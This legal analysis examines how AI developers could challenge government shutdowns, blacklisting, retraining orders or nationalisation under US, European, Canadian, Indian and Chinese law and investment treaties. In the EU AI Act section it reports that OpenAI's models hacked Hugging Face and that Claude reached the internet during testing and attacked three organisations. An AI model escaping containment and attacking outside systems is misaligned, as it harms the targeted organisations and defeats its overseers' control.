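The government would cite Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters or lose federal funds. The Court reasoned that students would not mistake the recruiters' views for the schools' own. Soldiers using a retrained Claude on a classified network would not take its answers for Anthropic's opinions either. The developer's claim would be stronger if the government ordered changes to the public version.

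### Bills of attainder

The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named or easily identified person without a trial. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the pay of three federal employees whom a congressional committee had accused of subversion.

A company must show that the law singles it out and that the burden is a punishment. Judges ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments such as confiscation or exclusion from a profession, whether it reasonably serves another purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish. Technology companies have lost on this second requirement:

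- Kaspersky: in 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using the Russian company's security software. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that Congress was protecting government computers from a foreign threat. The company could still sell to everyone else.
- Huawei: a 2018 law stopped agencies from buying the Chinese company's equipment and from dealing with contractors that relied on it. In 2020 a federal judge in Texas upheld the law as a limit on how the government spends its money.
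- TikTok: in 2024 the D.C. Circuit found that the sale-or-ban law was not a punishment, because it addressed a future risk and the owner could sell. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling.

Consolidated Edison won such a case in 2002. After a leak at the company's Indian Point nuclear plant in 2000, New York passed a law that declared the company had failed to take reasonable care and stopped it from charging customers for the cost of replacement power. The Second Circuit struck down the law because the legislature had found the company at fault and punished it without a trial.

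If Congress wrote the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic into law, the law would closely resemble the Kaspersky ban and would probably survive. A law forbidding private companies to deal with Anthropic because it had defied the president would be much closer to the New York case. The Bill of Attainder Clause would not have helped Anthropic in 2026, because courts generally apply it to legislatures, and both the Pentagon's designations and the Commerce Department's letter came from the executive branch.

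### Treating one company worse than its rivals

Equal protection applies to executive officials as well as legislatures. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees it against the states, and courts read the same guarantee against the federal government into the Fifth Amendment's due process clause. Equal protection claims usually concern groups, but one person can also bring a claim.

Grace Olech asked an Illinois village to connect her home to its water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), the Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". Such a plaintiff must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

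Anthropic could have used this argument against the June letter. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, yet rival models stayed on sale. But the government would need only a rational reason, such as Fable 5's greater overall ability, and it also pressed OpenAI to limit a new release two weeks later. The claim would be even weaker against the Pentagon. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that public employees cannot bring class-of-one claims over personnel decisions, and some lower courts have extended that rule to government contractors. Anthropic was also not in the same position as rivals that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

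Unequal treatment may help a developer more as evidence in a retaliation suit. If officials shut down a critic's model but leave an equally capable rival's on sale, a judge has reason to doubt their explanation. Under the California court's approach, the government would have to prove that it would have shut the model down even without the criticism.

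## How the same claims fare outside the United States

AI developers sell their models in many countries, and some have offices or data centres abroad, so they can also face measures from governments that the US Constitution does not bind. In Europe, a developer can rely on a national constitution, the European Convention on Human Rights and, against EU institutions, EU law.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

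The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom and every EU member. Under Article 34, any person, group or "non-governmental organisation" can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that one of these states has violated its rights. The Court counts private companies as non-governmental organisations but excludes ministries, local councils and other organs of the state. In 2007 it accepted a complaint from Iran's state-owned shipping line because the company operated as an ordinary business and had no public powers. A developer in which a government held a minority stake could therefore still apply.

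The applicant's nationality does not matter, so an American developer with an office in Paris could bring a case against France. It would first have to take its claim through the French courts, then apply to the Strasbourg court within four months of the final decision. Cases there take years, and when the court finds a violation, it sometimes awards money but rarely orders the state to withdraw the measure.

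Protocol 1 to the Convention protects the "possessions" of "every natural or legal person", so it expressly covers companies. Switzerland, where several AI developers have research offices, has never ratified it. The Court distinguishes between depriving owners of property and controlling how they use it. In both cases, the state must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights.

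The European Court of Human Rights reads "possessions" broadly. In 2007 it held that the American brewer Anheuser-Busch had a possession in its application to register "Budweiser" as a trademark in Portugal, although the company lost its case. Secret model weights would probably qualify too, but the Court has not decided a case about them.

#### Losing a licence

A licence can also bring a business within the protocol, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden* (1989). Tre Traktörer ran a restaurant that was licensed to serve alcohol. Tax inspectors had found large errors in the recorded drink sales from a few months in 1980, when another company with the same owner ran the restaurant. The county authority first issued only a warning, and a criminal court acquitted the owner. A national board then overruled the county, which revoked the licence with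 immediate effect in July 1983. The company said the restaurant had to close the next day.

The judges treated the company's economic interests in running the restaurant as possessions, because the business depended on the licence and lost value without it. But the company had kept its lease and equipment, so they found that Sweden had controlled the use of its property rather than taken it. They unanimously upheld the revocation without compensation, even though the authorities could have chosen a milder measure.

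A developer that lost its licence to release a model could more easily show a protected interest before the European Court of Human Rights than in an American takings case. It would still probably receive no compensation if the state had a plausible safety reason.

Tre Traktörer did win under Article 6 of the Convention, which entitles people to a hearing before an independent court in disputes over their civil rights. No Swedish court could review the revocation. The company recovered 60,000 kronor in legal costs but none of the nearly 4 million it claimed in losses, because the judges would not guess how a Swedish court would have ruled.

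Article 6 also limits governments' use of national security to keep disputes out of court. Tinnelly, a demolition firm in Northern Ireland, was refused a contract at a power station and alleged religious discrimination. A British minister certified that the refusal protected national security, and the law treated his certificate as conclusive. In 1998 the Court found a violation, since a judge could have examined the evidence without making it public. A European government that blacklisted an AI supplier or stopped its exports would face the same objection if no court could check its reasons.

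### How little compensation can be enough

In 1977 the United Kingdom nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding industries by taking the companies' shares. Parliament based compensation on what the shares were worth, or would have been worth on the stock exchange, between September 1973 and February 1974. It chose that period because the new government's plans could not yet have affected prices, but this meant that compensation did not reflect the rapid growth of some of the companies over the next three years.

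In Lithgow v. United Kingdom (1986, reproduced on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu), former owners of nationalised companies complained that the government had paid them too little. British Aircraft Corporation's annual pre-tax profit had risen from £13.7 million in 1973 to £39.9 million in 1976. Its owners valued it at £275 million or more and received £95 million. The government paid £5.3 million for Vosper Thornycroft, a warship builder whose former owner said it had £5.5 million in cash on the day of the transfer.

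The Strasbourg court found no violation of the property right. It held that a state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but that economic reform can justify paying less than the market price. It would accept Parliament's judgment unless that was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Under a similar formula, the owners of an AI company whose value had grown tenfold since the reference period would receive a tenth of its current worth. They could argue that this was not reasonably related to its value, but they would be much less certain of success under Lithgow than under the American rule of full market value.

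Foreign owners may be entitled to more compensation than domestic ones. Protocol 1 refers to the general principles of international law, which require compensation when a state expropriates foreigners' property, but the Court held that these principles do not protect a state's own nationals. If France nationalised the AI company Mistral on terms like the British ones, its American investors could argue for more compensation under these principles, but its French founders could not.

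Shareholders can also receive nothing. The British bank Northern Rock ran out of cash in 2007 and survived on about £27 billion in Bank of England loans, plus government guarantees. When the government nationalised it in February 2008, its shares were trading at 90 pence, valuing the bank at about £379 million. Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and that the bank had gone into administration, a form of insolvency. On those assumptions, he concluded that the government owed the shareholders nothing.

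The largest shareholder, the investment fund SRM Global, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights with another fund and a group of small investors. In *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the court unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible. It accepted that paying shareholders for value created by public loans would encourage other banks to take risks and expect a rescue. This reasoning would not apply to an AI developer that funded itself, but it could apply to one that the state had saved from bankruptcy, and a government might try to extend it to a company that depended on subsidised compute.

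A company can win at the European Court of Human Rights even after it has been liquidated. The Russian oil company Yukos complained to the Court in 2004 about enormous tax demands. The authorities then sold its main production business, and Yukos went bankrupt and ceased to exist in 2007. The Court continued with the case because a state could otherwise escape a complaint by liquidating the company that made it. In 2011 it found that Russia had denied Yukos a fair hearing and violated its property rights, partly by collecting the debt too quickly. But it did not find that Russia had misused the tax case to destroy the company.

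In 2014 the Court ordered Russia to pay Yukos's shareholders about €1.87 billion. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that payment would violate the Russian constitution, and Russia left the Convention in 2022. The shareholders have no practical way to enforce the judgment through the Strasbourg system.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

The closest European precedent for shutting down a licensed technology is Germany's nuclear phase-out. In 2002 Germany allotted each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing. In December 2010 parliament increased these allotments enough to keep the plants running for another 12 years on average. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened three months later, and by the end of July 2011 parliament had cancelled the increases and set a closing date for every plant. The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to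 the constitutional court.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law that shut the country's nuclear plants. It held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* that the state expropriates property only if it, or someone it favours, acquires the property. Germany had acquired nothing by shutting the plants, so the companies had no automatic right to compensation. The court still considered whether the burden on them was proportionate. That depended on what they had lost, according to the court's official summary of the ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016).

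| What the companies had | Did the constitution protect it? | What the state owed |
|---|---|---|
| The plants | Yes, as ordinary property, but their effect on the public gave parliament wide freedom to regulate them | Nothing for the phase-out as such |
| Operating licences | Not as property in their own right | Nothing |
| Electricity allowances from 2002 | Yes, as part of the right to use the plants; they had made up for earlier restrictions | A remedy for two companies that could not use up their allowances in time |
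| Electricity allowances from 2010 | Only weakly, because they were a recent political decision | Nothing |
| Money invested in the plants between December 8, 2010 and March 16, 2011 | Yes, because parliament had just encouraged it | A settlement for spending that the reversal had made worthless |

The companies argued that Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants. The judges accepted this but held that parliament could act anyway, because the use of a high-risk technology depends on whether the public accepts the risk. A German government that banned a type of AI model after an accident abroad would cite this passage.

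Vattenfall could bring a constitutional complaint in Germany even though the Swedish state owns it. German state-owned companies cannot claim constitutional rights, because the state cannot both owe these rights and hold them. That reasoning did not apply to Sweden, which has no duty to guarantee constitutional rights in Germany and no power there. Without this complaint, Vattenfall would also have had no legal protection against an act of parliament. The judges called this an exception and relied partly on the EU right of companies to set up business in other member states. A state-owned AI company from China or the Gulf could not rely on that right.

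The court gave parliament until June 2018 to correct the law. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had still not done so. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, and in return the companies promised to withdraw all their lawsuits. Clean Energy Wire, a news service, lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for the energy company EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. According to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*, the companies had once put their losses at about €19 billion, so they settled for roughly an eighth of that sum ten years after the law passed.

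Under this ruling, a German order to stop running a model would not be an expropriation, however costly it was. If officials took a copy of the weights for the government's own use, the developer could argue that this was an expropriation because the state had acquired something. Germany's constitution allows expropriation only under a law that also regulates compensation. A developer affected by a ban would do best to show that a specific recent law had encouraged its spending, for example by providing for a licence that guaranteed it a period of operation.

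Article 15 of Germany's constitution also lets parliament transfer land, natural resources and "means of production" to public ownership in return for compensation. No German parliament has used it. In 2021 a majority of Berlin's voters supported using it against large housing companies, which revived a debate over how much the state would have to pay. Whether a trained model counts as a means of production is an open question.

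### Challenging a decision under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safety measures, and restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

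The first cases may come soon. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of December 6, the Commission was still studying the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

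#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts research and testing on a model before the provider places it on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

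The exemption's wording makes that interpretation hard to defend. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially, and a company does not supply a model that escapes from a test. The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of companies that already sell the most powerful models in Europe, which must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. Under that argument, the Commission would be investigating an existing provider for poor risk management, and the escaped model would be evidence.

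#### Suing in Luxembourg

A provider can challenge a Commission decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union by arguing that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an important procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers. It has two months, plus ten days for distance, to file in the General Court. It can then appeal on points of law to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice.

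The provider has to wait for a decision with binding effects before it can sue. In 1981 the Court of Justice refused to hear IBM's challenge to the opening of a competition case against it, because opening a case was only a preparatory step. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably get the same answer if they sued over the opening of formal proceedings. They would have a better argument that the court should hear a challenge to a demand for information, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

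Customers have little chance in this court. If the Commission addresses a decision to one provider, anyone else who challenges it must normally show that it affects them directly and in a way that sets them apart from everybody else. A European law firm that lost access to a model would be one of many users, so it would find standing much harder to establish here than Legion would in the United States.

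Suing does not suspend the decision. The provider can ask for an interim order to suspend it, but judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could hardly show that losing sales of one model in one market threatens its survival.

#### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

The EU's own bill of rights contains three provisions that a provider could use.

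Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before EU officials take an individual measure against them, to see their file and to receive reasons. The AI Act adopts the procedure in the EU's product-safety rules, which give a company at least ten working days to respond unless the matter is urgent.

The Court of Justice has enforced the right to be heard in security cases. In 2001 the EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of terrorism, without telling him the evidence. The Court annulled the freeze in 2008 but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and relisted him, so like Hesai he stayed on the list despite winning in court. He won again in 2013.

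Urgency can defeat a claim to be heard before the government acts. A few days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the broadcaster RT without first hearing its side. The General Court upheld the ban because the war required a very quick response. The Commission could use this reasoning if a model were attacking European hospitals, but could not easily use it for incidents it had spent months studying.

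Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. A provider would benefit most from this protection if officials disclosed its trade secrets during an evaluation. The AI Act also forbids such disclosure.

Article 16 of the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, but the protection is weak in practice. Sky Österreich, an Austrian broadcaster, had paid for exclusive rights to football matches, but EU law required it to let competitors use short extracts for news and to charge them only for its technical costs. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the rule, holding that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways if the limits are proportionate. An AI provider would do better to argue that the Commission could have achieved the same safety with a milder measure than ordering withdrawal.

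If the provider wins, the court annuls the decision and the Commission may adopt a new one. The provider can recover damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, so an honest mistake on a difficult technical question would rarely qualify.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that the Chinese company Wingtech bought in 2019, shows how a state can help remove an owner from control without taking any shares. In September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to bar Nexperia for a year from making major changes to its assets, intellectual property, business or staff. The ministry feared that the company would move its technology to China.

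Nexperia's European managers also went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. It suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech, and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which left carmakers short of chips.

The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025 after talks with Beijing, but Wingtech did not get control back. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber kept its measures in place while it investigates the company, which could take until August 2029, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). These company-law measures, which need no finding that national security is at stake, may last almost four years, compared with less than two months for the ministry's emergency order.

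Both sides have since gone to court for money:

- In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August.
- Nexperia has begun proceedings in Amsterdam to claim $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries, accusing them of building a separate supply chain to compete with it.
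- On November 2 the Dongguan court barred Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day, as ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026) reports.

On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber responded with its own order, forbidding Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business and telling it to withdraw some of its claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Penalties for disobeying can reach €300 million. Wingtech says that the ruling has no effect in China and that it will appeal, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

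The managers whom the Dutch court appointed have proposed splitting Nexperia. Wingtech would keep the Chinese business, and outside investors would take a majority of the rest. Wingtech calls this "an expropriation", according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*.

Dutch judges may not test acts of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they can test them against the European Convention. Under Protocol 1, the present measures look more like control of property than deprivation, because Wingtech still owns the shares. A forced sale of its majority would be much closer to deprivation, and the Convention would require a payment related to the shares' value. A foreign owner of a European AI company could face the same sequence if local managers asked a court to protect the company from its parent.

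### Canada, India and China

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects "life, liberty and security of the person," but its drafters deliberately left out property. In Irwin Toy v. Quebec (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that companies cannot claim the rights to life, liberty and security. A developer could still use the Charter's protections for expression and against unreasonable searches, which do cover companies.

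Canadian judges protect property mainly by interpreting statutes. They presume that parliament intends to pay for what it takes unless it clearly states otherwise. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada made the government compensate Manitoba Fisheries, a fish exporter whose business had gone to a new state monopoly, because the law creating the monopoly did not rule out payment. The Court treated the exporter's goodwill as property, which would help an AI developer whose customers the state had taken over.

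But Canada's parliament can refuse to pay compensation if the law says so clearly. The Canadian government had managed disabled veterans' pensions for decades without investing the money or paying interest. In 1990 parliament barred claims for the past interest, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law in 2003. If Canada nationalised a developer under a law that expressly denied compensation, the company would probably have no constitutional claim to it.

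India once protected owners much more strongly. In July 1969 the government took over the country's 14 largest private banks. Rustom Cooper, a shareholder and director of one of them, the Central Bank of India, sued. The government argued that only the banks could sue. In R.C. Cooper v. Union of India (1970), the Supreme Court agreed that shareholders cannot sue merely because the state has harmed their company, but held that they can if the same measure impairs their own rights. The exception matters because some constitutional freedoms, including the freedom to carry on a business, belong only to citizens, and a company is not a citizen.

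Cooper won by ten votes to one because the law had stopped the 14 banks from doing any banking while their rivals carried on, and its compensation formula left out assets such as goodwill. Within days, the government nationalised the banks again and fixed the compensation for each. Parliament then weakened the constitutional right to compensation in 1971, and in 1978 removed property from the list of fundamental rights.

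Article 300A of India's constitution now provides only that the state may not deprive anyone of property "save by authority of law". Judges have used this phrase to restore some of the old protection. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that it requires notice, a hearing and fair compensation, in a case about a city that had taken a plot of land. An AI developer could rely on that decision, but could not be sure how judges would apply it to a national takeover.

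Since 2004, China's constitution has protected citizens' lawful private property and required compensation when the state expropriates it. No Chinese court can strike down a statute for violating the constitution, so a developer has to rely on ordinary laws. It can sue an agency over a particular decision, but not one about defence or foreign affairs. The Foreign Investment Law entitles foreign owners to fair compensation for expropriation, but makes the government's national-security decisions on foreign investments final.

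Chinese law can still help a company whose interests match the state's. Wingtech has won two asset freezes in Dongguan while losing in Amsterdam. A Chinese AI company would probably not do as well against its own government.

### Investment treaties

A foreign owner may have a claim that domestic owners lack. Under investment treaties, states promise to compensate each other's investors for expropriation and to treat them fairly. An investor can usually bring a claim before international arbitrators instead of the host state's courts. The arbitrators award money but almost never cancel the government's measure.

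Vattenfall filed an arbitration claim against Germany in 2012, while its constitutional complaint was pending, under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy (Wilhelm and Grittmann 2016). It asked for €4.7 billion, according to IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* (2021). E.ON and RWE, as German companies, could not bring such a claim against their own country. Vattenfall received more than half of the 2021 settlement, but this does not prove that the arbitration raised the amount, because Vattenfall also had large unused electricity allowances.

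A Swedish company in the same position would have more difficulty today. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that arbitration between an investor from one member state and another member state conflicts with EU law, and in 2025 the EU left the Energy Charter Treaty.

A case from India shows how arbitrators might treat seized compute. Devas, an Indian start-up with investors in Mauritius, had leased satellite capacity from a state company. In 2011 the Indian government cancelled the deal, saying it needed the radio frequencies for the military and other public uses. Arbitrators found in 2016 that security needs justified taking 60 per cent of the frequencies, but that taking the other 40 per cent was expropriation. They later awarded the investors about $111 million. A government that seized a foreign-owned data centre for defence but used part of it for civilian services could similarly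 owe compensation for the civilian part.

Security and health measures often survive such claims. Philip Morris lost a case against Uruguay in 2016 over large warnings on cigarette packets, because the arbitrators considered the rules a reasonable use of the state's power to protect health. Huawei brought a claim against Sweden in 2022 over its exclusion from 5G mobile networks, which is much closer to blacklisting an AI supplier.

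American developers have few investment treaties to rely on. The United States has no treaty with China, India, Britain, France or Germany that gives investors access to arbitration, and American investors can no longer bring new claims against Canada under NAFTA. A developer could hold its foreign business through a subsidiary in a country with better treaties, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business to a Hong Kong company after Australia announced plain cigarette packaging, and in 2015 arbitrators dismissed its claim as an abuse of rights.

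Wingtech may be better placed, since China and the Netherlands have an investment treaty. Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages* reports that Wingtech wants $8 billion from the Dutch government, but does not say where it has made the claim. The figure may be confused with Wingtech's 8-billion-yuan suit in China.

The same treaties could help foreign investors in American AI companies. Singapore's state investment fund GIC holds shares in Anthropic, and the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States allows arbitration. Under such treaties, investors can often claim compensation when their shares lose value, which the AIG ruling prevents shareholders from doing in American courts. But the agreement exempts any measure that a government "considers necessary" for its essential security, and the United States would rely on that exception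 in almost any dispute over a frontier model.
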